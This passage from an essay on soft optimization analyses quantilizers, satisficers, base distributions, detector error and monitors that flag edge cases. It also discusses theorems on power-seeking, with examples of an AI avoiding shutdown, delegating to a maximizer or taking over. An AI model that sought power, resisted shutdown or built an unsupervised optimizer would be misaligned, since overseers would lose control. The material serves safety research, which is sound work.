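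The planner's own proposals would be the easiest base distribution to obtain, because the planner generates them anyway. A competent planner would often propose useful plans, since it has learned what tends to work. But its proposals aren't drawn from a record of human behavior, which would keep extreme plans rare, and training can change them. They would also be hard to check. Byrnes points out that researchers can show a person a picture that confuses an image classifier, but an AGI's thoughts may be much harder to understand.

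Another suggestion avoids human data by giving lower-impact actions a higher base probability, where impact is measured by an action's effect on the AI's ability to attain other goals. High-impact plans would then be rare, but safety would depend on the impact measure, which could have errors of its own.

### When good plans are rare

A safe base distribution can still be useless if it too rarely produces plans good enough for the task. Suppose such a plan comes up once in a billion draws. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would choose one at most once in 100 million attempts. For it to choose one reliably, q must be near one in a billion, and the bound on its expected harm is then about a billion times the base distribution's expected harm.

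Good plans can be this rare without making the quantilizer dangerous, as long as extreme plans are much rarer. If every plan above the cutoff is either good or extreme, the chance of picking an extreme one depends only on the ratio of extreme plans to good ones. If one plan in a billion is good and one in a trillion is extreme, that chance is 0.1%, the same as in the example. But to be 95% confident that extreme plans are that rare, people would have to examine about three trillion plans and find no extreme ones.

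The planner would also need about a billion proposals for each choice, unless it used a search instead of sampling. The search would have to stay within the amplification cap. One idea for checking this is to train a second system to bet, at fixed odds, on whether a plan came from the search or from the base distribution. If the second system can win money, the search has amplified some plans too much.

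Stuart Armstrong uses graphs of each plan's score against its hidden cost to illustrate when quantilization works. In the favorable case, most plans have low scores and low costs, a smaller group has high scores and low costs, and an even smaller group has the highest scores and enormous costs. The designers want the top q fraction of plans to include most of the middle group. If q is too large, the quantilizer mostly picks mediocre plans, as it does in the example at q = 0.5. If q is too small, every plan above the cutoff has enormous costs.

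Another of Armstrong's graphs has no middle group, and every high-scoring plan has a high cost. We can reproduce this in the example by removing the good plans and giving their probability to the ordinary ones. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 then has an average true value of about zero, compared with 0.9 for the base distribution. Armstrong attributes such failures to the score. But the base distribution could also be a cause, since the detector in this example would score good plans correctly if the base contained any.

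Armstrong also considered choosing among all plans whose scores are within some percentage of the best score. This rule is less likely to let in mediocre plans but more likely to leave only harmful ones. In the example, only extreme plans score within 10% of the maximum.

His more promising idea is to change the task so that good plans become common. Suppose an AI gets a utility of 1 for making a paperclip and nothing extra for making more. The designers could leave steel, melting equipment and robot arms within its reach. At least one safe plan would then score close to the maximum, and there would probably be many others like it. The designers can be fairly confident about this because they could work out how to make the paperclip themselves. The idea is therefore limited to tasks that people can already see how to do safely.

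Even for the narrower tasks that Carey thought might suit quantilization, the AI must not make rare, enormous benefits less frequent. Butterfly effects, in which a trivial action has huge consequences much later, make this condition hard to meet. Suppose every ordinary action eventually does 1,000 units of either good or harm, with equal probability. The average effect is zero, but the expected harm is 500, so the bound on expected harm for a quantilizer with q = 0.1 is 5,000. That bound would be useless even if the base were a perfect record of ordinary human behavior.

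Ignoring these effects would be hard to justify for a goal as broad as human flourishing. Pure imitation keeps its guarantee even when they matter, so Carey favored work on systems that reproduce human reasoning. Such systems could think faster than people, but not better.

### A base distribution on which the detector is accurate

The best reply to the objection is that the base distribution can include unsafe plans, as long as the detector is accurate on it.

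*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) argues that designers usually pick a score with some range of behavior in mind. For example, someone who wants self-driving cars to improve traffic might reward a higher average speed, which goes with shorter commutes among ordinary human drivers. A score can therefore be good for one distribution of behavior and bad for another.

Taylor's 2016 post *Another view of quantilizers* applies the cost bound to errors in the score. Let e(x) be the amount by which the detector overrates plan x, or zero if it doesn't overrate it, and let ε be the average of e(x) under the base distribution. Since e(x) is never negative, it counts as a cost, so a quantilizer's average overrating is at most ε/q. The average true value of the plans it selects is therefore at least their average score minus ε/q.

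Designers can try to measure ε by testing the detector, and they can choose the base distribution to match their tests. Suppose half the plans in a base distribution have a true value of −1000, 40% are ordinary and 10% are good. Sampling directly from it would give an average of about −499. But if the detector never underrates the good plans and overrates plans by only 0.01 on average, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 is guaranteed an average of at least 4.9. It rarely picks the terrible plans because the detector gives nearly all of them low scores.

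Quantilization can turn average accuracy into a guarantee about the plans the planner selects, so it contributes more than the original objection implies.

The usefulness dilemma remains, because a q of one in a billion multiplies the detector's average error by a billion. Designers who know the root-mean-square error, which gives large mistakes more weight, can instead prove a bound of that error divided by √q. At the same q, this multiplies the error by only about 32,000. But the root-mean-square error is often much larger than the average error. In the original example, the root-mean-square error is 10.2 and the average overrating is 0.102. At q = 0.1, the bound from the root-mean-square error is therefore 32, while the bound from the average is 1.02.

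A better selection rule can't avoid the problem. Huang and colleagues consider any method that can sample from a base model and has access to each output's score and base probability. They define a coverage number C, which is large when the outputs of some better policy are rare in the base. They prove that, for any such method, there are true values and scores for which the method falls short of the better policy by at least ¼ · √C times the scores' root-mean-square error. When C is a billion, that is about 7,900 times the error.

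The ε/q argument also requires the test cases to come from the base distribution. If some plans are up to r times as likely in the base distribution as they were in the tests, the bound grows to rε/q. If the base distribution contains plans that could never have appeared in the tests, the argument gives no bound.

For Byrnes's planner, the test cases would be labeled videos, while the base distribution would be over plans. He calls one part of this mismatch the "first-person problem". A clip of Alice deceiving Bob can teach a detector to recognize deception between other people, but the AI needs to recognize deception in its own plans. Byrnes would welcome an AGI that dislikes being deceptive, but if it disliked *people* being deceptive, he would want to shut it down before it escaped human control. He suggests that programmers might find how the AI represents itself and use that to translate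 between deception by others and deception by the AI, but he isn't sure how.

New situations widen the gap. Cohen and colleagues note that developers of self-driving cars keep encountering road conditions that their enormous datasets don't contain. An AI that acts in the world also creates new situations, so its success can make old tests less relevant.

A changing world model can cause the same trouble even if the world itself doesn't change. As the AI learns, its internal representation of a plan may drift until the frozen detector responds to something unrelated to human flourishing. The error that designers measured before deployment would then be a poor estimate of the current error. They could return to labeled videos from time to time, as Byrnes suggests, but they would have to do it before the drift caused harm.

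Finally, tests can miss rare errors. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example with three possible outputs:

| Output | Base probability | True acceptability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

A maximizer always picks the third output, which is the worst, even though the correlation between score and acceptability is about 0.88. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 picks that output only 4% of the time and has an average acceptability of 0.88, compared with 0.74 for the base distribution. With q = 0.02, the quantilizer always picks the third output, just as the maximizer does.

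The error is harder to detect in the example with 10,000 plans, because a test of 1,000 plans would probably include no extreme ones. The designers would then find no error and a perfect correlation between score and true value. The true correlation under the base distribution is slightly negative, about −0.03, because the few extreme plans are so bad. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a planner can improve on the base distribution if its score correlates positively with true value there and it is suitably penalized for departing from the base. A stronger correlation allows a lighter penalty. Designers who relied on the test would therefore apply almost no penalty, even though their score doesn't meet the condition of positive correlation.

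### Setting q from measured error

Gillen's version of soft optimization builds the measured error into the choice of plan. The planner gives each plan a probability distribution over how good it might be, instead of a single score. The designers measure the error B in how these distributions predict the true values of plans from the base distribution. If a rule with a maximum amplification of 1/q chooses the plans, the same argument as before shows that the error on those plans is at most B/q, up to a constant that prevents negative values.

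The planner then considers every assignment of true values consistent with this limit. It chooses the distribution of plans with the highest average value in the worst of these cases. As the designers' information about true values improves, B falls and the planner can select more strongly. Gillen describes the result as an agent that is "dumber when in unfamiliar territory".

In some of Gillen's simulations, the best distribution also drops the plans with the highest estimates, because those estimates are too uncertain, so it isn't a quantilizer. This is one answer to Altair's question about cutting off the upper end, and it would exclude the example's extreme plans if the detector reported high uncertainty about them. Gillen thinks that learning when to be uncertain is much easier than learning human values. An AI could simply become less certain as a situation gets further from its training.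 But image classifiers reported high confidence in the images that fooled them, so a detector might not report high uncertainty when it should.

To estimate B, designers can test the detector on examples held out of training and use a statistical inequality to account for sampling error. This requires the test examples to come from the same distribution as later plans. Designers could also use a theoretical bound that doesn't require a test set, but such bounds are often loose. Gillen cites one that limits the error of a handwritten-digit classifier to about 16%, when its estimated true error is 1.8%. With q = 0.1, an error of 1.8% would guarantee at most 18% after selection, while the theoretical bound would give a limit of 160%, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

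Gillen argues that the base distribution should be a human imitator, or at least a distribution whose outcomes people can evaluate, and that q should follow from the uncertainty about true value. He is answering critics who think quantilization leaves both unexplained. He rejects a uniform base over plans because designers would struggle to prove a tight error bound on it and the planner would need a lot of selection to find anything useful.

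Gillen concedes that people will be tempted to bypass the limit because it reduces what the AI can do. A commenter on the post suggested that developers may not notice they have lowered q too far until it is too late, because each small reduction brings some extra benefit and little extra harm. Gillen hopes that a q derived from evidence will be less tempting to adjust than one set by hand. Another commenter objected that nearly every way of limiting an optimizer is the best response to some worst-case problem, so a proof of optimality is only as convincing as the claim that its worst case resembles the real one. Gillen agreed, but argued that guarding against errors that selection itself favors is the right problem to solve.

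### Removing strange plans from the base

Byrnes is "cautiously optimistic" that a simple algorithm could monitor the AI's thoughts and detect edge cases, where its learned concepts stop working. He suggests watching for high uncertainty in the detectors' outputs, or new kinds of conflict between them. Other possible signs are that the AI's predictions of reward swing between too high and too low as it attends to different aspects of the same plan, or that its world model settles on a state to which it assigns a very low probability.

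If a monitor flags a plan, the AI could automatically give it negative valence and drop it. Byrnes presents this as a way to make an AI conservative, not as part of quantilization. But dropping flagged plans before selection effectively removes them from the base distribution, which a quantilizer depends on for its safety.

Suppose a monitor in the original example flags 99% of extreme plans, but also half of the good plans and a tenth of the ordinary ones. Once the flagged plans are removed, good and extreme plans together make up about 5.8% of the new base distribution. A quantilizer with q set to that fraction would pick an extreme plan 0.002% of the time and have an average true value of 4.98. Without the monitor, the best it could do was to pick an extreme plan 0.1% of the time, with an average true value of about 4.0.

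A maximizer would gain nothing from the same monitor, because ninety extreme plans would still get through and it would choose one of them. A quantilizer can benefit from an imperfect monitor if the plans the monitor misses are rare in the base distribution. The penalty on unusual outputs in *From Curiosity to Caution* is similar, but it lowers a suspicious output's score instead of removing the output.

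Byrnes has no good answer to what should happen after the monitor detects an edge case. If the AI drops every doubtful plan, it may be unable to do anything. He doesn't consider inaction dangerous for an early AGI, as long as it isn't in charge of a crashing airplane. But if the AI failed to act all the time, programmers would probably reduce the monitor's sensitivity until the AI became useful, and the remaining caution might not be enough.

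The AI could instead stop and ask people about the plan. A simple program could shut it down and print its neural activity, but people might not be able to interpret the printout. An AI that *wanted* to ask for clarification could explain itself much better. However, this desire would be another learned concept with its own edge cases. The AI might have to decide what to do when its supervisor is drunk, or whether it may ask a leading question, and no separate monitor would catch a mistake.

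Cohen and colleagues propose a more formal way to ask for help. Their "pessimistic" imitator keeps a set of plausible theories about what a person would do, and gives each action the *lowest* probability that any of those theories assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help. If the true theory is in the set, which designers can make very likely, no action gets a higher probability than the real person would give it, so an action the person would never take gets zero.

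A quantilizer could use these probabilities without scaling them up to 1, and ask for help whenever they don't add up to q. No plan would then be more than 1/q times as likely as it is for the real person, so the cost bound would be relative to real human behavior and not to a flawed imitation of it. The AI would sometimes have to wait for a person. An earlier theorem by Cohen and other colleagues shows that these requests for help become rare over time. But the ideal imitator is impossible to compute in practice, and nobody yet has a good approximation. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might be a step toward one, though they are reluctant to rely on such a group where a mistake could be catastrophic.

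## Would a softer planner still build a maximizer or seek power?

All of these rules limit how the planner chooses among plans, but one of those plans may be to build a second system that maximizes. The planner could choose that plan while following its rule exactly, and the rule would then no longer protect anyone. Soft rules may also lead to power-seeking even when nobody builds a maximizer, because most outcomes an agent could bring about require it to gain power first.

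### Armstrong's argument

Stuart Armstrong made the case about building maximizers in 2011, in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. His satisficer accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a target. If its utility is the number of paperclips and its target is 9, it is content once it is 90% sure that it has made ten. Armstrong compares a world that contains an agent maximizing some utility function U with a world that contains an agent satisficing U:

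E(U, given a maximizer of U) ≥ E(U, given a satisficer of U)

A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, so its expected utility is at least as high as a satisficer's. If a satisficer has a strategy that meets its target, it can therefore also meet the target by turning itself into a maximizer and letting its new self choose the strategy. This is easier when the original strategy is complicated and self-modification is simple. Armstrong concludes that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers, unless their programmers have written extremely good rules against this kind of self-modification.

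The inequality holds only if the new agent pursues the same U, is at least as competent as the old one, and isn't punished by other agents for being a maximizer. A badly built maximizer may therefore do worse. Armstrong mentions the last condition himself, and one commenter thought it might matter a good deal, since an AI that tries to take over the world will meet opposition and may lose, while people might grant it something modest.

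Even where the inequality holds, it doesn't determine what the satisficer will do, because the satisficer is indifferent to extra expected utility once a plan reaches the target. Armstrong's conclusion therefore rests mostly on his claim that becoming a maximizer is *easier*, which is a claim about how the planner searches.

A commenter called BruceyB supplied a case in which the satisficer has to switch. Sally, whose target is 9 paperclips, goes on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down she gets 10. Sally knows that after a win she would accept the 9, because 9 meets her target. Her expected total as a satisficer is therefore

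½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5,

which is below the target. A maximizer would hold out for the 10 and expect

½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9.

So before the toss, rewriting herself as a maximizer meets Sally's target and staying as she is doesn't.

The case depends on a narrow range of targets, because Sally needs to change only if her target is above 8.5 and no higher than 9. If it were 8.5 or less, she could stay a satisficer. If it were slightly above 9, she would turn down the 9 paperclips anyway, without any rewriting.

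She also wouldn't need to change if she could choose a complete strategy before the toss and stick to it, as agents do in updateless decision theory. Her strategy would include refusing the 9. Armstrong accepted this but took it as support for his view, because such a satisficer already behaves like a maximizer in cases like Sally's. If it couldn't work out every strategy in advance, it might also rewrite itself as a precaution. Another commenter pointed out that when several strategies reach the target, the updateless satisficer, unlike a maximizer, still chooses among them by its original tie-breaking rule.

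### May, tends to, or must

It is easy to run together the claims that a satisficer *may* build a maximizer, that it *tends* to, and that it *must*.

Armstrong's inequality supports the claim that a satisficer may build a maximizer. If some strategy reaches the target and the satisficer can build a competent maximizer, then building one will usually reach the target too. Denying the satisficer access to its own code wouldn't prevent this, because it could build the maximizer as a separate machine. One commenter expected satisficers to do this fairly often, using maximizing helpers to gather resources, and warned that the helpers might keep going unsupervised after the satisficer had reached its target. Another noted that a self-copying paperclip factory could be extremely dangerous without being anything like a maximizer.

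Whether a satisficer tends to build a maximizer depends on how it picks among the plans that pass, and designs called satisficers differ in this. A search that tries simpler plans first might soon find "build a maximizer", since that plan is short and leaves the detailed planning to the maximizer, while a search that draws from a record of human plans might almost never propose it. A satisficer must build a maximizer only when no other plan passes, as in Sally's case.

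Armstrong's advice to treat satisficers as being as dangerous as maximizers depends on something close to the claim that satisficers tend to build maximizers, but the inequality shows only that they may. The advice is still a sensible precaution when nobody knows how a planner breaks ties.

Several commenters tried to define a satisficer that would have no reason to become a maximizer. One proposal was to cap the number of paperclips before taking the expectation. A gamble with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips produces 10 in expectation, so Armstrong's satisficer would accept it. An agent that counts at most 9 paperclips would reject it and make 9 paperclips instead. An ordinary paperclip maximizer would take the gamble, so the capped agent has good reason not to become one. But as Armstrong replied, the capped agent is already a maximizer of a bounded utility function, so it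 has the usual incentive to make success ever more certain.

Armstrong had also tried to design an agent that, once its expected utility reached the target, must keep it above the target. He found that the agent would then blind itself or turn itself off, because without new information its expected utility could never fall.

A more promising suggestion was an agent with a utility of 1 if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise. This agent strictly prefers not to become a paperclip maximizer, because a maximizer would overshoot. The same reasoning applies to any agent that becomes less satisfied once expected utility rises past some point, including the agents with upper limits that Jobst Heitzig's project designs. However, such an agent might still build a powerful optimizer to keep the expected number between 8 and 11. Armstrong returned to the subject in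 a 2017 post, *Agents that don't become maximisers*.

Armstrong says that setting thresholds on several quantities doesn't avoid the argument either. He would combine them by taking the smallest margin by which a plan clears any threshold, and require the expected value of that margin to be positive. A commenter accepted that this gives a single satisficer but thought it might be a safer one, because if the thresholds covered a large share of the hundreds or thousands of things people care about, it would be hard to clear them all while ruining the rest. This somewhat supports Byrnes's idea of using many detectors, provided that a single plan can't fool them all.

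### Approving a rule and being stable under it

In *Reflective stability*, Yudkowsky distinguishes two properties. An agent is *reflectively consistent* if it would approve of building another agent that chooses the way it does, and *reflectively stable* if it would build *only* agents that choose that way. A satisficer with a target for expected utility is reflectively consistent, since another satisficer would probably reach the target. It isn't reflectively stable, because it may equally approve of building a maximizer. Stability isn't good in itself, since a paperclip maximizer is stable in its goal and tries to build only other paperclip maximizers.

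Arbital adds that a planner can introduce optimization through much smaller steps than building a whole new agent. Installing a thermostat already forces part of the world toward a particular temperature, and a planner will make many such devices and subroutines. A satisficer could be sure of staying mild only if all its thinking ran on fixed algorithms that never maximize and it built nothing more complicated than a pocket calculator.

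People have the same loophole. A clever enough person who wants to put in only reasonable effort may build an AGI to do the work, because that is easier. Arbital would therefore count building a hard optimizer as hard optimization, however little effort it takes, while building an equally mild system could count as mild. To apply this standard, the planner would need a way to measure how hard another system optimizes.

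### How would a concept detector score delegation?

Armstrong's satisficer judges a plan by its expected consequences, but a concept detector scores the planner's representation of the plan. The score of "build a system that maximizes this score" therefore depends on what that representation contains. If it contains racks of computers running a search, the plan may look nothing like human flourishing and score no better than an ordinary plan. If it contains the happy people whom the new system is supposed to help, the plan may score as well as a good one. If it contains a detailed picture of the future that the new system would choose, the plan could score as high as an extreme plan, because the new system would choose the highest-scoring future.

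Armstrong's inequality therefore applies here only if the detector's score for building a maximizer reflects its scores for what the maximizer would go on to do. This is more likely if the planner works out the consequences of its plans. A planner with poor foresight might reject building a maximizer for a bad reason, or build one without predicting what it would do.

Byrnes expects that a plan to tamper with the AI's own beliefs would score low. A plan to delegate might not, because delegation changes the world itself, possibly in ways the detector would rate very highly.

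A plan to delegate can also be dangerous without scoring especially well. If the new system would choose an extreme plan, building it has a true value of about −1000 in the example with 10,000 plans. But the detector might give the plan to build it a 5, the same as a good plan, so an upper limit on scores wouldn't exclude it.

Suppose we add a plan to build a maximizer to the example, with a base probability of one in a million. The table shows roughly how much each rule amplifies that probability, depending on the plan's score.

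| Rule | Score of 1 | Score of 5 | Score of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisficer with a threshold of 5, sampling by base probability | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Boltzmann selection with base weights, β = 0.5 | 0.34 | 2.5 | 4,500 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

An amplification of 10 gives the plan a probability of one in 100,000. Boltzmann selection is safer than the other two rules if the detector scores the plan at 5. It is far worse if the detector scores the plan at 20, because the planner then builds the maximizer about 0.45% of the time. A satisficer that tried the simplest plans first might build the maximizer every time.

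### Would a quantilizer delegate?

MIRI's answer to Armstrong's argument, in its announcement of Jessica Taylor's paper, is that maximizing can be a very effective way to satisfice but isn't necessarily an effective way to quantilize. A satisficer needs a good enough result, which a maximizer can deliver. But a quantilizer has to choose plans with particular probabilities, and handing the choice to something else doesn't help it do that. If its base distribution gives delegating to a maximizer a very low probability, the quantilizer will rarely delegate, even when that would raise its expected score.

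The cap on amplification makes "rarely" precise. If plans to delegate have a total base probability of d, a quantilizer chooses one with probability at most d/q, however highly the detector scores them. A quantilizer is still not reflectively stable as Yudkowsky defines it, because it will occasionally build a maximizer unless its base distribution never does or the plan scores below the cutoff. But it improves on a satisficer, whose threshold alone doesn't limit the probability of choosing a plan to delegate.

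How small d is depends on whom the base distribution imitates. Most people have never built a powerful maximizer, partly because they lack the ability. A planner that imitates software engineers, who often write programs to maximize things, might propose delegating to a maximizer fairly often, and more often if it could build an AGI. If one plan in a thousand in the base distribution delegates to a maximizer, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could do so up to 1% of the time. A single such choice might be enough, since the maximizer would still be there when the quantilizer made its next choice.

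If designers draw the base distribution from the typical behavior of people who lacked the planner's abilities, they may underestimate the danger of giving the planner those abilities. They would need to know what people would do if building a maximizer were easy.

### Counting outcomes

The worry about power applies even if the planner never builds another system. A 2021 paper by Alexander Turner, Prasad Tadepalli and others showed that, in certain environments, most reward functions make it optimal to stay alive and keep options open. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli study which outcomes a selection rule favors when someone changes its utility function, and they show that an agent doesn't need to be optimal to tend to seek power.

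Their example is Pac-Man. He can go left, where a ghost kills him, or right, where he eventually gets either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Death gets the 10 in only two of them, so a maximizer stays alive in the other four. The maximizer stays alive more often only because staying alive leads to two possible outcomes and dying leads to one.

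The next table gives the chance that Pac-Man chooses death under different rules. The rules depend on the three outcomes only through their utilities, and each row covers two of the six arrangements.

| Utility of death | Maximizer | Boltzmann selection, β = 1 | Satisficer, threshold of 3 | Quantilizer, q = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 99.3% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 0% | 0.7% | 50% | 50% |
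| 0 | 0% | less than 0.01% | 0% | 0% |

Every column averages one third, the same chance of death as if Pac-Man picked one of the three outcomes at random. A softer rule responds less sharply to the utilities, but averaged over all six arrangements, it chooses survival as often as a maximizer does.

The general theorem concerns a set of outcomes A and a larger set B. It applies when a rule is *retargetable* from A to B in n ways:

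1. Take any utility function for which the rule is more likely to choose from A than from B.
2. There must be n ways of shuffling its utilities among the outcomes that each make the rule more likely to choose from B.
3. Every shuffled function must be different, including those that come from different starting functions.
4. Each function that favors A is then matched with n functions of its own that favor B. So among all the shuffled versions of any utility function, at least n times as many favor B as favor A.

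In Pac-Man's case n is 2, because death can swap utilities with the cherry or with the apple.

Turner and Tadepalli prove that this holds for any rule that depends only on the options' expected utilities, provided that B contains n "copies" of A. Their list includes Boltzmann selection, satisficers that choose uniformly among acceptable options, the best of k uniform draws, and quantilizers with a uniform base distribution. It also includes agents that *minimize* utility, so the tendency doesn't come from optimizing too hard.

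The requirement about copies is stricter than a requirement for more options. Suppose staying alive offers Pac-Man only two gambles, a 70% chance of a cherry and a 30% chance of an apple, or the reverse. Staying alive still offers two options and dying only one. But if the utilities are 10, 8 and 0, a maximizer prefers death in four of the six ways of assigning them to cherry, apple and death. When death has utility 8, for example, the better gamble has an expected utility of only 7.

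The paper's larger example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game that begins in a room with deadly traps. An agent that leaves the room can reach far more different screens within 1,000 steps than one that stays, so most ways of assigning rewards to the final screen make it best to leave. But DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning method, never learned to get out of the first room, so no choice of reward could have redirected it to the rooms beyond. Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to be more retargetable, because people want systems that they can direct to many different tasks.

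### Why a non-uniform base distribution can escape the theorem

The uniform base in the theorem is a distribution over *outcomes*, which is very different from a uniform distribution over keystrokes. The paper's analogy is that turning a steering wheel at random is not the same as driving to a random destination. An agent that picks outcomes uniformly is as likely to pick a future that takes years of skilled work as one that takes no work.

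The probabilities in a non-uniform base distribution belong to particular outcomes, so they don't change when someone shuffles the utilities. Suppose Pac-Man's base distribution gives death 98% and each of two fruits 1%. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 then chooses death 100%, 98% or 96% of the time, depending on whether death's utility is 10, 5 or 0, so death is more likely than survival however the utilities are arranged.

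The same numbers apply if death represents leaving people in control and the fruits represent outcomes that need a great deal of power. The cap on amplification then limits the chance of a power-seeking outcome to at most 0.02/0.5, or 4%. This limit holds for *every* utility function, so no counting is necessary.

The protection disappears if q is too small. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer picks whichever outcome has the highest utility, and four of the six arrangements favor survival again. Boltzmann selection with the same base weights and β = 1 has the same problem. If a fruit has a utility of 10 and death has 0, the exponential outweighs the base probabilities and Pac-Man survives about 99.6% of the time.

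If 98% of the base distribution is harmless inaction, designers will probably rerun the planner until it produces a plan that accomplishes something. The risk then depends on the share of power-seeking plans among those that accomplish anything. In the Pac-Man example that share is 100%, so rerunning the quantilizer until it chose something other than death would remove all of the protection.

### What the count doesn't show

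The theorem counts shuffled utility functions but doesn't give the probability that training will produce any particular one, and the paper says that it doesn't prove people will build AI that seeks power over the world. The result may not apply, or may not be worrying, if the AI's goals match human interests, if its choices can't be redirected in this way, or if they can be redirected only between immediate actions, not final outcomes.

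If each plan leads to its own outcome, the 9,000 extreme plans in the 10,000-plan example contain nine copies of the other 1,000. So for any of the listed rules with a uniform base, at least nine times as many ways of shuffling the scores favor extreme plans as favor the rest. But a trained detector is a single assignment of scores, and training on examples of human flourishing wouldn't produce most of the shuffled versions, because they give the good plans' scores to random plans. The count therefore adds little to the main reasons to expect high scores for extreme plans, which are edge instantiation and the experiments with image classifiers.

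Turner has become one of the stronger critics of how people use these results. In his thesis, Turner (2022) wrote that most goals conflict with ours, and that an intelligent agent would therefore very probably resist correction. But in an essay from the same year, *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argued that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce agents that pursue reward. During training, reward reinforces the thinking that led to it, and the trained agent may pursue something else. If so, we can infer little about trained agents from a theorem about agents that optimize a reward function. Turner has since said that he misdirected thousands of hours into proving theorems about power-seeking.

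This objection is weaker for Byrnes's planner, which uses its detector to rate plans when it chooses between them as well as during training. Turner's other reservations apply more directly. One is that the theorems consider every way of shuffling utilities among outcomes, whereas practical objectives depend on a limited number of features, such as points scored or resources collected. Restricting the objective to features can strengthen the tendency or remove it. For example, if one path leads to positive amounts of every feature and the other to negative amounts, an agent that dislikes every feature takes the negative path, however its weights are shuffled among the features.

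Turner also rejects the step from "most functions have this property" to "training will probably find one that has it". Neural networks can learn to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples, even though almost every function that fits those examples gets nearly all the rest of the 100 million possible problems wrong. Someone who only counted functions would expect the networks to fail on new problems, because the count leaves out that training favors some functions over others.

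Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes a similar criticism of the 2021 model and thinks it should also apply to the theorems that build on that model. He imagines a choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two values would make him a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more ways to shuffle his values so that they favor crime, but it does not make him much more likely to commit a crime. He thinks the same is true of an intelligent agent with reasonable training.

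Thorstad also asks what happens if designers replace an agent's single "shut down" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, that the agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there, which gives designers an easy way to make agents harmless. But if a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep are much the same, the number of states is not a good guide to what the agent would do.

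A uniform base distribution has the same weakness. Splitting each extreme plan in the example into ten slightly different versions would raise the extreme share of the list from 90% to about 99%, without any change in the world or the detector. A base distribution drawn from human behavior avoids this because the ten versions would share the original plan's probability.

Thorstad also objects that "power" in the theorems means being well placed to achieve a range of possible goals. An agent could seek such power in order to help humanity, save the whales or drink green tea. Showing that it would disempower everyone takes a further argument about what it wants and how much it is willing to sacrifice. Thorstad could use more money for many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

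His comparison with a decent person assumes that training has already produced roughly decent values, but whether it has done so in a concept detector is the point in dispute. The labeled videos constrain the detector's scores quite tightly for ordinary plans and much less for plans unlike anything in the videos, so shuffling only the scores of those unfamiliar plans is less absurd than shuffling all of them.

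Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, take roughly this approach. They assume that an agent has learned one of the goals consistent with the rewards it received in training. They then prove that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation where it can either shut down or avoid shutdown. The proof relies on simplifying assumptions, but it partly answers the complaint that the earlier theorems ignored training.

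*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) also defends a limited version of the claim. It formalizes power in several ways and shows that each kind is useful for a wide range of goals, though to different degrees. It argues that such results predict behavior better when agents have a chance to gain absolute or near-absolute power. A planner confined to small tasks would seldom have that chance, but one that could take over the world would, as in Byrnes's example of an AI that stops human society from ever changing. A uniform base distribution would give such a planner no reason to avoid taking power.

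## Do the rules still work when plans are built thought by thought?

The guarantees so far cover one choice among finished plans. Byrnes's planner builds each plan out of many small choices about what to think next, and this repetition weakens the guarantees. The planner also learns from the scores, so its later proposals depend on what it chose before, and this learning can remove the guarantees altogether.

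### Ten choices or ten steps

Suppose the planner in the example with 10,000 plans makes ten choices with q = 0.1. Each choice has a 0.1% chance of being an extreme plan, so the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1%. For ten draws from the base distribution, the chance is about 0.1%, so the planner's risk is still only about ten times the base risk. Jessica Taylor analyzed the case where choices are independent and both scores and hidden costs add up. The cost bound then holds for the total because it holds for every choice. But the total grows with each choice, and after about 700 choices the planner has probably picked at least one extreme plan.

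Choices that depend on each other are more dangerous. Suppose an extreme plan consists of ten thoughts in a particular order. None of them is strange, since a person who has had the earlier thoughts has the next one a tenth of the time, but that person completes the whole chain only once in ten billion attempts on average. If each of these thoughts outscores its alternatives, it fills the top tenth at its step, and a planner that quantilizes every step with q = 0.1 follows the chain every time. Quantilizing makes each thought 10 times as likely at its step, so the whole chain becomes 10¹⁰ times as likely.

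This requires high scores all along the chain. Byrnes's planner could well produce them, because a thought gains valence when it leads to other high-valence thoughts.

Designers could keep the total amplification at 10 by selecting less strictly at each step. For ten steps, q would have to be about 0.79, so the planner could reject only the lowest-scoring 21% of its thoughts at each step. For 1,000 steps, it could reject only the lowest 0.23%, and the detector would have almost no influence on any single thought.

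They could also rank whole sequences of choices and quantilize once. But according to MIRI, Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The running example suggests one reason. Suppose the planner faces 100 independent choices, ranks complete sequences by total score, and picks from the top tenth. A typical sequence from the base distribution contains ten good plans. Sequences in the top tenth contain only about 15 on average, because luck mostly evens out over 100 choices. Quantilizing each choice separately would give nearly 100. Ranking whole sequences instead lowers the chance of at least one extreme plan only from 9.5% to about 5%, because a single extreme plan adds almost as many points as five good ones and so lifts its whole sequence in the ranking.

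A related concern, raised on Arbital, is that a quantilizer may choose policies that fall short of a good long-term outcome if that outcome is very improbable on the world's present course. A future in which people flourish far more than they do now could be such an outcome.

### Quantilizing a whole policy

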